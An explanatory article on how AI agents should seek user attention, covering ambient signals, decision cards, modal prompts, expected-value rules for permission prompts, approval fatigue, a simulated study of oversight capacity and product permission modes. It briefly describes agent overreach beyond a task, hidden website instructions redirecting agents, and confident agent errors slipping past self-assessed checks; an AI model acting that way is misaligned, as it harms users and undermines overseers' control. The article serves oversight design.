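# Graduated interruption design for AI agents: ambient signals, inline decision cards and focused modal prompts

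## The three forms of interruption and the terms needed to compare them

Graduated interruption design is a way of deciding how forcefully an AI agent should seek its user's attention. An agent that sorts mail, runs commands or buys things for someone has to report some of what it does and ask about some of what it plans. The interface can show the message in a badge that the user is free to ignore, a card that stays in the conversation until the user answers it, or a dialog that blocks the rest of the application. Designers choose among these mainly by considering how soon a late answer causes problems and how much of a mistake the user could undo. Users may stop reading dialogs if one appears for every small step, but if the agent uses only badges, they may not notice a purchase until after it is made.

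### Agents, actions and the reasons for asking

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets the model's output change something outside the conversation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides such a system into four parts: the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the program around the model that assembles its input, offers it tools, keeps its memory and enforces permissions. The system runs in a loop in which the model picks a step, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks the next step.

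An action is a step that reaches the environment. It is often a tool call, in which the model writes the name of an operation and its arguments (for example, "archive" and a list of 212 messages) and the harness passes the call to the mail service. Where a program offers no such interface, the agent reads screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard. Either way, the harness controls what happens between the model's proposal and the change in the environment, and any request for permission comes at that point.

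Suppose a user tells an assistant to clear the inbox and move Thursday's flight to Friday. The instruction leaves many details open. Zhu and Cai give the example of "handle my travel", which sets no spending ceiling, names no acceptable airports and does not specify whether the agent may make a non-refundable purchase. So the agent may have to ask for a missing fact, a password or the authority to spend. Sometimes it must ask because two policies conflict, or because someone has to take responsibility for a judgment it cannot make. The agent also has to report back, because the user needs to know the state of the inbox and the booking before doing anything with either. A report may also be the only way for the user to learn of overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the task required, such as cancelling the hotel along with the flight.

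In the course of this errand the assistant comes to four actions.

| Action | If the user answers late | If the action was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the newsletters | The inbox stays full a little longer | The user moves them back |
| Reserve a Friday seat free of charge, for 20 minutes | The reservation lapses and the fare may go with it | The user lets it lapse |
| Permanently delete old mail | The old mail takes up space for another day | The mail is gone |
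| Buy a non-refundable ticket before the price changes | The ticket costs more | The user has paid for a useless ticket |

The two columns on the right vary independently. Deleting the mail is as final as buying the ticket, but it can wait until next week.

### What each form does

An ambient signal is a badge, colour, status line or small window that shows the agent's state without blocking anything. An example is a line of grey text at the edge of the screen that reads "Archived 212 newsletters". The user may notice it immediately, later or never, and the agent keeps working in each case.

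An inline decision card is a request for a decision that sits in the conversation or work area, and the user can do other things before answering it. *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, describes a fairly strict version for one-time decisions. The card "is not a dialog" and must not trap focus (the place on the page where keystrokes go), and the conversation must stay reachable while the request is pending.

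A focused modal prompt is a dialog that takes keyboard and visual focus. The user must answer it before continuing in that application, but can still switch to a different program. The technical definition comes from *Dialog (Modal) Pattern*, part of W3C's guidance on accessible interfaces. Everything underneath a modal dialog is inert, and the Tab key cycles only through the dialog's own buttons. The Escape key closes the dialog, so the designer has to decide what closing it means for the action.

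Real products mix these forms. Cloudscape Design System also has an "authorization dialog" that opens just above the box where the user types. It takes keyboard focus when it appears, as a modal prompt would, but it is part of the chat, like a card. Anyone comparing products therefore has to classify prompts by how they behave rather than what they are called.

An interruption's form is also separate from what the agent asks. A permission prompt is any request to allow or deny one action before it runs, and it can be a card or a dialog. A plan review presents a whole proposed course of action to the user before any of it starts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan preview and step confirmation as distinct points of oversight, along with the user's power to pause the agent or take over. A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a type of action.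 A user who picks "Always allow" in Cloudscape's dialog answers a permission prompt and sets a standing rule with the same click.

### Holding the action and interrupting the user

Holding an action and interrupting the user are separate design decisions. Holding an action means that the agent does not perform it until someone answers, whatever the user is doing meanwhile. Interrupting the user means that the interface takes their attention away from what they are doing, whether or not the agent is holding an action.

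The assistant can post a card at nine in the morning asking to delete the old mail, then hold the deletion for seven hours while the user is in meetings, without disturbing anyone. The Agent2Agent protocol for passing tasks between agents, which Zhu and Cai review, supports this kind of wait by letting a task enter an "input-required" state and continue under the same identifiers once the answer arrives. By contrast, a dialog that opens over a half-written letter to announce that the assistant has bought the ticket breaks the user's train of thought but does not delay the purchase. Adding an Approve button would not help. Zhu and Cai write that if the agent has already committed an irreversible action before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

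The field's vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "blocking approval gate" for risky actions, which blocks the agent, whereas a modal dialog in the W3C sense blocks the user. In Roitman's sample code, the approval request appears as a box in the running list of the agent's steps. The rest of the page stays live, except that the user cannot send new chat messages until the agent's run ends, and so cannot ask about the request before answering it. "Interrupt" is also ambiguous. Roitman discusses approval requests under the heading "When to Interrupt the Agent", while *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) uses the word for controls that let a user stop an agent mid-operation. A claim that a design "interrupts less" could therefore mean that it halts the agent less often or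 that it halts the user less often, and a design can easily do one without the other.

A hold also needs a rule for what happens when the user doesn't respond. In Roitman's code, the program waits five minutes for permission to send an email and then skips it, so silence counts as refusal. For medium-risk actions, he suggests a non-blocking notice and a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, in which the user can cancel before the action becomes final. In that case, silence counts as approval. Under Cloudscape Design System's guidance, an agent that never gets a response should cancel the action and report that nothing ran. Both rules have drawbacks for the non-refundable ticket, since a user who is away would either miss the purchase and pay the higher fare or own a ticket that no person had reviewed.

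### Urgency and reversibility as matters of degree

Urgency is how fast the loss from a late answer grows. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a Microsoft Research paper that first appeared in 1999, sorts email messages into classes and gives each class its own rate of loss. In the simplest case the rate is constant, so if the loss is *c* per minute, an answer *t* minutes late loses *c* × *t*. The paper also allows the rate to vary over time. A message about a meeting loses value quickly as the meeting approaches and more slowly afterwards, because most of the options have gone by then. With the fare reservation, an answer in minute 19 is as good as one in minute 2, but an answer in minute 21 may be worthless.

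None of this measures importance. The old mail may include the only copy of a contract, and its deletion is still not urgent.

Reversibility is how likely someone is to be able to undo an action's effects after noticing them, how completely, and with how much effort or expense. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides it into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever undoes the action already has the power to restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. It is compensable if a further step can reach an acceptable equivalent with limited effort or expense that is known beforehand. It is hard to recover if repair needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort.

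Archiving the newsletters is restorable. The free reservation, strictly speaking, is not, because the airline has already set a seat aside, but it is compensable at no charge, which for most purposes is just as good. Deleting the old mail would be irreversible, except that the user's employer keeps backups, so the mail is only hard to recover. Circumstances determine the class as much as the command does, and they change with time. In a flight-booking illustration by Roitman, the interface offers an undo that is valid for 24 hours, after which the same booking falls into a worse class.

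An undo button can also mislead users about how much it reverses. Waghmare and Sufi point out that restoring a saved copy of a file may erase what a colleague has written since. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives a cancellation message as the way to compensate for a mistaken notification, but the recipient has presumably already read the notification. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the world, which it can roll back only in part. For example, erasing a ticket purchase from an assistant's context does not cancel the purchase. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for describing undo by its consequences, because reverting a local file does not retract a release.

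The inbox has a trap of this sort. Suppose one of the 212 "newsletters" was the airline's notice of a new departure time. The user can move it back with one click, but only if they find out it is missing, and moving it back won't help after the plane has left.

### Noticing, understanding and intervening in time

Human oversight of an action succeeds when the user notices there is something to look at, understands what the action would do, and steps in early enough to change the outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a solution only if that person can independently see into the loop, and that the person must also be able to understand and keep focus. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats the ability to step in as a separate requirement, which the interface has to support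 with informative feedback, among other things.

Each form of interruption can fail at a different point. The user may not notice a badge. A card may be clear but go unread until five minutes after a 20-minute reservation has expired. A modal prompt is very hard to miss, but a user who wants to get back to writing a letter can press Allow without taking in the word "permanently". The level of detail also affects what users catch. As Zhu and Cai observe, a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a single call, and a person who sees every call may miss the one that counts among hundreds. For example, a user who approves "Tidy old mail" doesn't see the cut-off date, while a user who gets three hundred permission prompts may overlook the one that deletes mail.

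The detection rate is the share of wrong or harmful actions that a reviewer stops when asked about them, and it most closely measures what oversight is for. It should be reported with the share of good actions the reviewer also stops, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate but makes the assistant useless.

Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that a person sees repeatedly, and it can affect a badge as much as a dialog. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without examining them after many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", in a coding agent that at the time asked by default before it ran commands or modified files. A user habituated to a badge never opens the decision card, while a user with approval fatigue opens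 every card and presses Allow. From outside, the second user is hard to tell from a careful one whose agent makes few mistakes, because a high approval rate fits both. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a 97% approval rate and adds that most of the requests are likely for safe, routine commands.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Zhu and Cai grade their sources by the claim each one can support, and it is useful to do the same here. Theory can identify the quantities that matter, such as the rate of loss from delay, and show which choice follows from given values, but it cannot supply the values. Design documents establish what a designer intends and how a product is supposed to behave. A specification may require the card to name the consequence of a deletion, but that doesn't show whether anyone reads it. Textbook advice like Roitman's belongs with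 design documents, even when it sounds sensible.

Studies of older alerts, such as browser warnings and hospital alarms, are a natural source of evidence on habituation because they can include people at work who have seen the same signal for months or years and have something real to lose. Their findings may not apply to agents, however. A browser warning has fixed text, whereas an agent may write its own request, and people may approve a recommendation without checking it because the agent framed it confidently. Experiments with agents test these requests more directly. Researchers can plant wrong actions and measure the detection rate by counting how many participants catch. But a participant who spends an hour with somebody else's inbox has little to lose from a bad deletion and little time to grow tired of being asked.

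Records from deployed agents cover real users over long periods, with their own mail and money, but they usually don't include the correct decision for each case. A log may show that a user approved a deletion after two seconds, but it rarely shows whether the deletion was a mistake. Interviews can recover some of the users' reasons, as far as they remember them. An incident report proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

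## Theory: when an interruption is worth its cost

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The basic theory of when software should interrupt someone predates AI agents. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described an assistant that can act without asking, ask the user first, or leave the user alone. The value of each option depends on how likely the user is to want what the assistant is offering, and the assistant should choose the option with the highest expected value.

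Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something in response, using a text classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages. At a low probability it did nothing, at a medium one it asked the user, and at a high one it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users who preferred to start LookOut by hand could have it show an ambient signal, a red check mark on its icon, whenever it would otherwise have stepped in.

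Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service. Horvitz scores every outcome between 0 and 1, so the expected value of acting is

*p* × (score for acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (score for acting when the user doesn't)

and the expected values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form. Suppose an assistant is moving a flight from Thursday to Friday and is unsure whether the user wants the hotel booking moved too. The scores here are invented.

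| | The user wants the hotel moved | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Move it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the assistant couldn't ask, it should move the hotel once *p* passes 0.625, where acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. If it can ask, asking is best for any *p* between about 0.17 and 0.9. If the user is halfway through a difficult letter and a question scores only 0.7 either way, that range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.7. If the score for asking falls below 0.625, the assistant should never ask. A question that was worth asking can therefore stop being worth it within half an hour, only because the user has started doing something else.

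Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with long messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when a message was longer. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut withdrew it. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user, which Horvitz calls "doing less" but doing it correctly.

One gap in this account is that Horvitz weighs a single service at a time, while an agent may have several requests competing for the user's attention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Ferreira would raise the warning now, the health alert at the next pause and the school messages later in a summary, unless the messages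 said that a child was on the way to hospital. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but the example shows that an assistant can't judge each interruption separately.

The other omission, which matters more for oversight, is that Horvitz's model has no term for a user who answers the question wrongly. This hardly mattered in LookOut, where a mistaken yes opened an unwanted calendar window, but a user who mistakenly approves a non-refundable ticket loses the price of the ticket.

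### Choosing the moment and the strength of the signal

Once the assistant has a question worth asking, the designer has to decide when the user sees it. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) distinguishes four methods. Its example is an operator who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents search for information that could affect the mission.

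- **Immediate:** an agent that finds something makes the operator stop steering and deal with it.
- **Negotiated:** the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look, or whether to.
- **Mediated:** the agents report to a go-between, such as a handheld digital assistant, which picks the moment.
- **Scheduled:** the agents may interrupt only at fixed times, for example every 15 minutes.

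A focused modal prompt is an immediate interruption, and an inline decision card is a negotiated one. If a program holds a question until the user stops typing, the interruption is mediated. A daily summary at noon is a scheduled interruption.

McFarlane compared the methods with 36 participants, who played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch falling people, while a separate matching task kept interrupting them. Participants played most accurately when they could negotiate. When interrupted immediately, they started the matching task soonest but answered it least accurately and made the most keying errors. With negotiation, they were slower to respond to interruptions and never finished some of them, but did better on nearly every other measure. McFarlane recommends negotiation in general and immediate interruption where small delays are critical. Seventeen participants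 liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last.

The matching task had nothing to do with the game, and McFarlane warns that related tasks might give different results. A permission prompt usually concerns something the user cares about, and a wrong answer can cost money. So the experiment supports letting users defer a question, though this delays their answers, but it doesn't show how well they would answer a question about a purchase.

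McFarlane also noticed, but did not test statistically, that some participants let matching tasks pile up and then felt obliged to clear the whole queue once they had opened it. A user who returns to a queue of decision cards may do the same and give the last ones little thought.

How strongly a display should call for attention is a separate choice. *A toolkit for managing user attention in peripheral displays* (Matthews, Dey and colleagues, 2004) describes software for displays at the edge of the user's attention, in which the designer gives each piece of incoming information a notification level. *A Taxonomy of Ambient Information Systems* (Pousman and Stasko) lists the group's levels as ignore, change blind, make aware, interrupt and demand attention. For an assistant that archives mail, "ignore" could mean a log entry that never reaches the screen, and "change blind" a counter that goes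 up without animation. A badge that changes colour would make the user aware. A banner that slides over the user's letter would interrupt, and a dialog that stays until the user answers it would demand attention.

According to notes on the toolkit by EQUIS Lab, a university research group, the more important a piece of information is, the more of the user's awareness it should take up. This makes sense for a display of news or weather, but an agent's requests also differ in urgency. If importance alone decided the level, the request to delete the old mail would appear in a dialog, when a card would do. The levels also don't specify whether the agent holds the action.

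### A simplified rule for permission prompts

Adding the chance that the user misses a mistake turns Horvitz's comparison into a rule for permission prompts. This rule is simplified, and is mainly useful for seeing which quantities matter and whether each one favors or weighs against a prompt.

Suppose an agent is about to do something, and the chance that the action is wrong is *p*. If nobody stops a wrong action, there is a chance *r* that someone notices it in time and undoes it, at a cost *U*. Otherwise the user loses *L*. A mistake that goes through therefore costs (1 − *r*)*L* + *rU* on average. A prompt stops a share *d* of the mistakes, where *d* is the detection rate, but the user pays *c* in attention and *w* in waiting every time, whether or not anything is wrong. The prompt pays when

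*p* · *d* · [(1 − *r*)*L* + *rU*] > *c* + *w*

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $600 non-refundable ticket that has a 2% chance of being the wrong one, and *c* + *w* is $0.50, the cost of a minute of the user's time at $30 an hour. If the user catches 90% of wrong tickets, the prompt is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $600 = $10.80. If the user catches 5%, it is worth $0.60. That is still ten cents more than the prompt costs, but it only reduces the average loss from wrong tickets from $12 to $11.40 per purchase.

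By contrast, asking before archiving newsletters isn't worth the interruption. If *L* is $5, *r* is 0.95 and *U* is $0.20, a mistake costs 0.05 × $5 + 0.95 × $0.20 = $0.44 on average. With the same 2% chance of error and a 90% detection rate, asking saves less than a cent, while the prompt costs $0.50. Even if every archived batch were a mistake and the user caught each one, asking would save only $0.44 per prompt.

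That calculation assumes every message in the batch is a newsletter. If the batch might include the airline's notice of a new departure time, *L* could be $600. With the other numbers unchanged, a prompt is then worth $0.54 at a 90% detection rate, just enough to justify it. But a user who sees "Archive 212 newsletters?" probably won't find the one message that matters, and at a 5% detection rate the prompt is worth $0.03. The agent would do better to leave the airline's mail out of the batch and ask about it separately.

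The form of the prompt changes *c* and *w*. In this example, a card costs $0.20 in attention because the user answers it between other tasks, and a dialog costs $1.00 because it interrupts the letter. The user gets to the card after about two hours, and there is a 10% chance that the fare rises by $80 in that time, so waiting costs an expected $8. The user answers the dialog at once. By comparison, a permanent deletion of old mail could lose the user $300 but can wait indefinitely. The ticket and the deletion both have a 2% chance of error and a 90% detection rate.

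| Action | Expected saving | Net value of a card | Net value of a dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | $10.80 | $2.60 | $9.80 |
| Delete the old mail | $5.40 | $5.20 | $4.40 |

Neither action is reversible, so both warrant a prompt, but only the ticket is urgent enough for a dialog. If the user has gone out, the dialog has no advantage over the card, because either would go unanswered until they return. Greater urgency justifies a more forceful prompt only until the expected cost of waiting reaches $10.80. Above that, holding the purchase costs more than the mistakes it would prevent, so the agent should not hold it.

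An ambient signal helps only after the agent has acted. It raises *r*, because a user who notices a mistake early has a better chance of undoing it. Suppose a status line raises the chance of recovering a wrongly archived message from 0.5 to 0.95. The saving is *p* times the rise in *r* times (*L* − *U*), or 0.02 × 0.45 × $4.80, which is about four cents. At $30 an hour, five seconds of attention is worth about the same, and that is enough time to glance at the status line.

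### What the rule leaves out

The rule has no term for the chance that the user refuses a good action. If the user turns down 5% of correct ticket purchases and each refusal costs $50 in higher fares, this reduces the prompt's $10.80 benefit by 0.98 × 0.05 × $50 = $2.45. If the user turns down a quarter of them, the prompt does more harm than good.

Someone also has to estimate *p*, the chance that the agent is wrong. If a scheme relies on the agent's own estimate, the agent will ask only when it is unsure, and its confident mistakes will go through without a prompt. A designer can partly avoid this problem by requiring a prompt for every action where *L* is large and *r* is small, whatever the agent's estimate.

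Expected values suit frequent small losses better than rare large ones. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $60,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $6, but few people would treat the two alike. The loss may also fall on someone else, such as a client whose file is sent to the wrong address. A user who counts only their own losses will ask for too few prompts.

The rule also treats the risk of each action as independent, but an agent's mistakes often come from one misunderstanding. If the assistant has the wrong Friday, it will book the flight, the hotel and the hire car for the wrong date. A user who catches the error at the flight prevents all three mistakes, so an early prompt can be worth much more than a calculation for the flight alone suggests. Researchers have studied where to place confirmations within a long task as a separate modelling problem, in experiments with agents.

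### Attention as a shared budget

The sums above use a fixed detection rate for each action, but in practice every prompt lowers the rate for the prompts that follow. If 98% of requests are fine, a user who presses Allow without reading is right 98% of the time and saves a minute per request. Careful reading seldom finds a problem, so people do less of it, and they also get tired. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line quoted in *Attention & Interruption Management for Systems Design*.

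This changes the value of prompts that look harmless. Suppose the assistant asks about 50 batches of newsletters before it asks about the ticket, and by then the user's detection rate has dropped from 90% to 40%. The ticket prompt is then worth $4.80 instead of $10.80, so the 50 earlier prompts cost the user $6 in lost protection, or $0.12 each. Each one saved less than a cent, so they did more harm than good even before counting the time spent answering them.

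*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) bases an argument about agent safety on this effect. A guard is a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. If one guard sends its reviewer five actions a day and another sends 500, the second reviewer may be pressing Approve by habit when the dangerous action arrives, even though most people would call the second guard safer.

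To see how much this could matter, Turan assembled 125 actions, such as installing a package, deleting a folder or deploying code, and labelled 83 of them as needing either approval or a block. A language model, helped by fixed rules for the clear cases, scored each action for risk. The guard allowed actions below a chosen score and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action within its capacity, a set number of reviews. Each review beyond that lowered its detection rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the rate reached 20% at the 65th review.

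| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about everything is less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. This result comes from the assumption about fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed block as 50 times worse than a needless question, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. The simulation involved no human reviewers, so it can't show that people tire at this rate or in this way.

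The assumed curve depends on the number of reviews and does not account for rest. Taken literally, it implies that a person with a capacity of 25 who answered five requests a day would fall to the 20% floor after 13 days and stay there. Real capacity is presumably a number of decisions per hour or per day, and a designer would need to know which before setting a limit.

The benefit of asking less also depends on the guard leaving out mostly safe actions, so that the dangerous ones reach the reviewer earlier. If the guard picked actions at random, asking about everything would be best, because even a worn-out reviewer in this simulation catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that skips review is never caught. Turan's guard was weak on these deliberately hard cases but still sorted well enough for the effect to appear. The 64% figure is no guide to a real product, because a much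 larger share of actions is harmless in everyday use and a guard that sorts equally well could leave out more than a third of them.

Sorting actions requires some agreement about which are dangerous, and Turan questions whether there is any. Turan had one language model label the same 125 actions in three roles, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which usually counts as moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some disagreement was bound to occur because Turan had given the roles different attitudes to risk and filled the set with borderline cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far real users would agree on ordinary actions.

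The detection rate is meaningless until someone decides which actions were wrong. For a personal assistant, the user can usually decide. A company whose employees share an approval queue needs a written policy; otherwise, whether the same deployment passes will depend on which employee reviews it.

The general argument depends on fewer assumptions than the simulation does. If users become less likely to catch a risky action as requests accumulate, and the agent's program can tell routine actions from risky ones better than chance, leaving out the most routine requests can protect the user better than asking about everything. Estimating the size of the gain requires measurements of real people.

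### Undo instead of confirmation

Some interface designers would drop most confirmations. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), David Platt compared the confirmation dialog to the boy who cried wolf. Aza Raskin's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (A List Apart, 2007) argues more fully that people form habits involuntarily. Someone who has closed a window and clicked "Okay" hundreds of times does both in a single gesture, and realises the mistake only after the work is gone.

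Raskin doesn't think a stronger warning helps, because a louder one makes people hurry to get rid of it. Some programs try to break the habit of dismissing warnings by demanding an unusual response. The game Guild Wars, for example, made players type a character's name before deleting it. Raskin objects that the player then concentrates on the typing instead of on whether to delete the character. He thinks Gmail did better by deleting a message at once and offering a link to bring it back.

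The UXmatters column *"Are You Sure?" Versus Undo* (2020) describes a designer who moved a delete confirmation out of a dialog and into the item's row in the list, and blocked a second tap for a tenth of a second to prevent accidents. Users said they liked it, but some still deleted items by accident or failed to finish deleting them, and the designer turned to undo. The column reports one practitioner's experience and gives no figures, but it suggests that a decision card won't necessarily work just because it isn't a dialog.

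The rule for prompts shows why undo is attractive. Using the earlier numbers, suppose a mail program can either ask for confirmation before archiving each message or offer an undo link afterward. Confirmation prevents 0.02 × 0.9 × $5 = $0.09 of expected loss and costs $0.50 each time. Undo prevents 0.02 × 0.95 × $4.80, also about $0.09, and costs the user almost nothing unless something goes wrong. It also leaves the user's attention free for the ticket. However, it takes more work from the developer, and according to a short summary of the same column, undo is hard to build into databases.

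Raskin's examples involve people throwing away their own work on their own computer, and undo is much less effective in other cases. Readers who commented on his article soon raised difficulties, including how to handle a colleague's later edits to a shared document. Several wanted an undo for email, and one proposed delaying each message before sending it. Another replied that people use email for urgent business and would resent the wait.

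A delay of that kind is a short hold in which silence counts as approval, rather than a real undo, and it helps only someone who spots the wrong address immediately. After delivery, the sender can only apologise or correct the message. Recovering a payment depends on the seller or the bank, and may involve a fee or a dispute. Disclosing data is even harder to reverse. A user can limit the damage from a leaked password by replacing it, but can't replace a medical record. For these actions *r* is close to zero, and the user's main protection is a decision made beforehand.

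Agents create another difficulty that Raskin had no reason to consider. Someone who deletes the wrong file by hand often notices the mistake within a second. When an agent deletes it, the user may be in a meeting and miss the undo link before it disappears. An agent's undo therefore needs to stay available long after the action, like a trash folder that keeps mail for 30 days rather than a link that lasts ten seconds. It also needs an ambient signal or a record that leads the user back to it.

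A designer can often have the assistant delay the irreversible step. The assistant can save an email as a draft, or move old mail to the trash instead of erasing it. For the flight, it can take the airline's free 20-minute reservation before asking about the ticket. The fare can't rise in that time, so a card is enough at first. If the user hasn't answered after 15 minutes, the reservation is about to expire and the fare could then rise, so a dialog becomes worth the interruption.

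## Guidelines and products: how actions are assigned to a form

Designers rarely have figures as exact as the invented ones in the last section. Platforms and agent products instead sort messages or actions into a few classes and give each class a form. Phone and app guidelines classify messages mainly by urgency, while agent products classify actions mainly by what they could damage and whether anyone could repair it.

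### Phones and apps: grading by urgency

Apple's *Managing notifications*, a guideline for app developers, requires one of four interruption levels for every notification other than a call or personal message. Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel*, the current technical reference, defines what the device does at each level.

| Level | Apple's example | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A restaurant recommendation | Adds it to the notification list, with no light or sound |
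| Active (the default) | A sports score | Lights up the screen and may play a sound |
| Time Sensitive | A package delivery or an account security issue | Does the same, even if the user has postponed or filtered other alerts |
| Critical | A health or safety warning | Does the same, and plays a sound even if the user has muted the phone |

Users can receive ordinary alerts in a summary at times they choose, or set up a Focus, which filters alerts during work or sleep. Both settings apply to Passive and Active notifications.

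Developers have an incentive to overstate urgency, and Apple limits their ability to do so. A Time Sensitive notification must concern something that is happening now or will happen within an hour. The first time an app sends one, the phone displays an explanation of the level and an option to turn it off, and the option reappears from time to time. Developers need special permission from Apple to send Critical notifications.

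Under these rules, the mail and travel assistant could send a Time Sensitive alert about a seat reservation that is about to lapse, but not about permanently deleting old mail, although the deletion could do more damage. None of the four levels would stop the deletion either, because a notification only carries a message. The developer has to program a hold on the deletion separately.

The quietest signal on these devices is a badge on an app's icon, which Apple lists among its notification styles. An assistant could use a badge to show that three decision cards are waiting, but the user couldn't tell from the number that one of them expires in ten minutes.

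Google's Material Design grades messages inside an app in much the same way. Its *Snackbars* guidance gives the lowest priority to the snackbar, a short message at the bottom of the screen that disappears after four to ten seconds and may carry one button, such as Undo. A banner stays until the user dismisses it or the problem goes away. A dialog has the highest priority and blocks the app until the user responds. Material Design's *Confirmation & acknowledgement* adds that an app needn't ask for confirmation if an action's consequences are reversible or negligible.

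Mozilla's *Banner*, part of the design system for Firefox, rates interruption and blocking in separate columns. A banner rates medium for interruption and doesn't block the user, while a dialog rates high and does. Neither column shows whether the software holds the action. Mozilla recommends dialogs for urgent, high-risk or destructive decisions, so the ticket purchase and the mail deletion would both get a dialog, even though the deletion can wait a week.

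That makes sense in an ordinary app, because someone who has just pressed Delete is looking at the screen and a dialog about the deletion hardly interrupts them. But an agent may propose the same deletion an hour after the user has turned to something else.

### Agent products: grading by consequence

Cloudscape Design System sets three levels of friction for agent actions. For a routine tool or command, the user chooses whether permission lasts for one call, for the current chat or permanently. For a single consequential action, such as releasing a new version of a shop's checkout service, the user approves or rejects it. For an irreversible action that affects one resource, the user has to type a confirmation phrase before the Allow button works. If the action affects several resources, a warning lists them. Raskin's objection to typed confirmations, that people concentrate on the typing,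 also applies to this phrase.

Cloudscape's example of an irreversible action is deleting three database clusters that have had no connections for 30 days. Two of them still have services pointing at them, so someone should check. But nothing in the example suggests that the check has to happen today, and the three grades don't take urgency into account.

Other products use simpler triggers. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent, Work, that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Users can easily predict when Work will ask, but the same rule would make an assistant ask about archiving newsletters, which wasn't worth the interruption according to the earlier calculation. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a trigger based on the website, and on some sites Claude needs approval for every action.

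OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes three safeguards for the company's browser agent: refusals of high-risk tasks, confirmation prompts before critical actions, and monitoring. OpenAI built on these controls for ChatGPT agent, which it introduced in July 2025 with the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*. The company said the agent's safeguards included user confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain sites. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* reported at launch that sending an email needed active supervision and that the agent would refuse to make a bank transfer.

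Watch mode takes the user's attention continuously without asking a question, so it is not a badge, card or dialog. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, ten minutes of supervision costs $5, while a prompt that takes a minute costs 50 cents. The extra expense makes sense only where a prompt could come too late or miss the problem, such as on a site where hidden instructions might redirect the agent between approvals. When the agent refuses a task, it needs none of the user's attention, but the user has to do the task themselves.

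OpenAI has withdrawn the product described in *ChatGPT agent*, which now directs users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four choices: deny an action, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account, or always allow supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer the last choice to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need an additional safety review. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that organisations build for their own staff need human approval by default for actions that write data. The agent's author can change this, so an employee may be working under a standing rule that a colleague wrote.

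### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users choose how much it asks. Anthropic documents six modes.

| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder without asking, but asks about most other commands |
| Plan | Researches and proposes changes, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan |
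| Auto | Has a second AI model check actions in place of the user |
| Don't ask | Refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything without prompts or checks |

The default has changed quickly. When Anthropic released a research preview of the automated check in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, asking the user was still the default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It is now the built-in default on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would also default to auto mode the following week.

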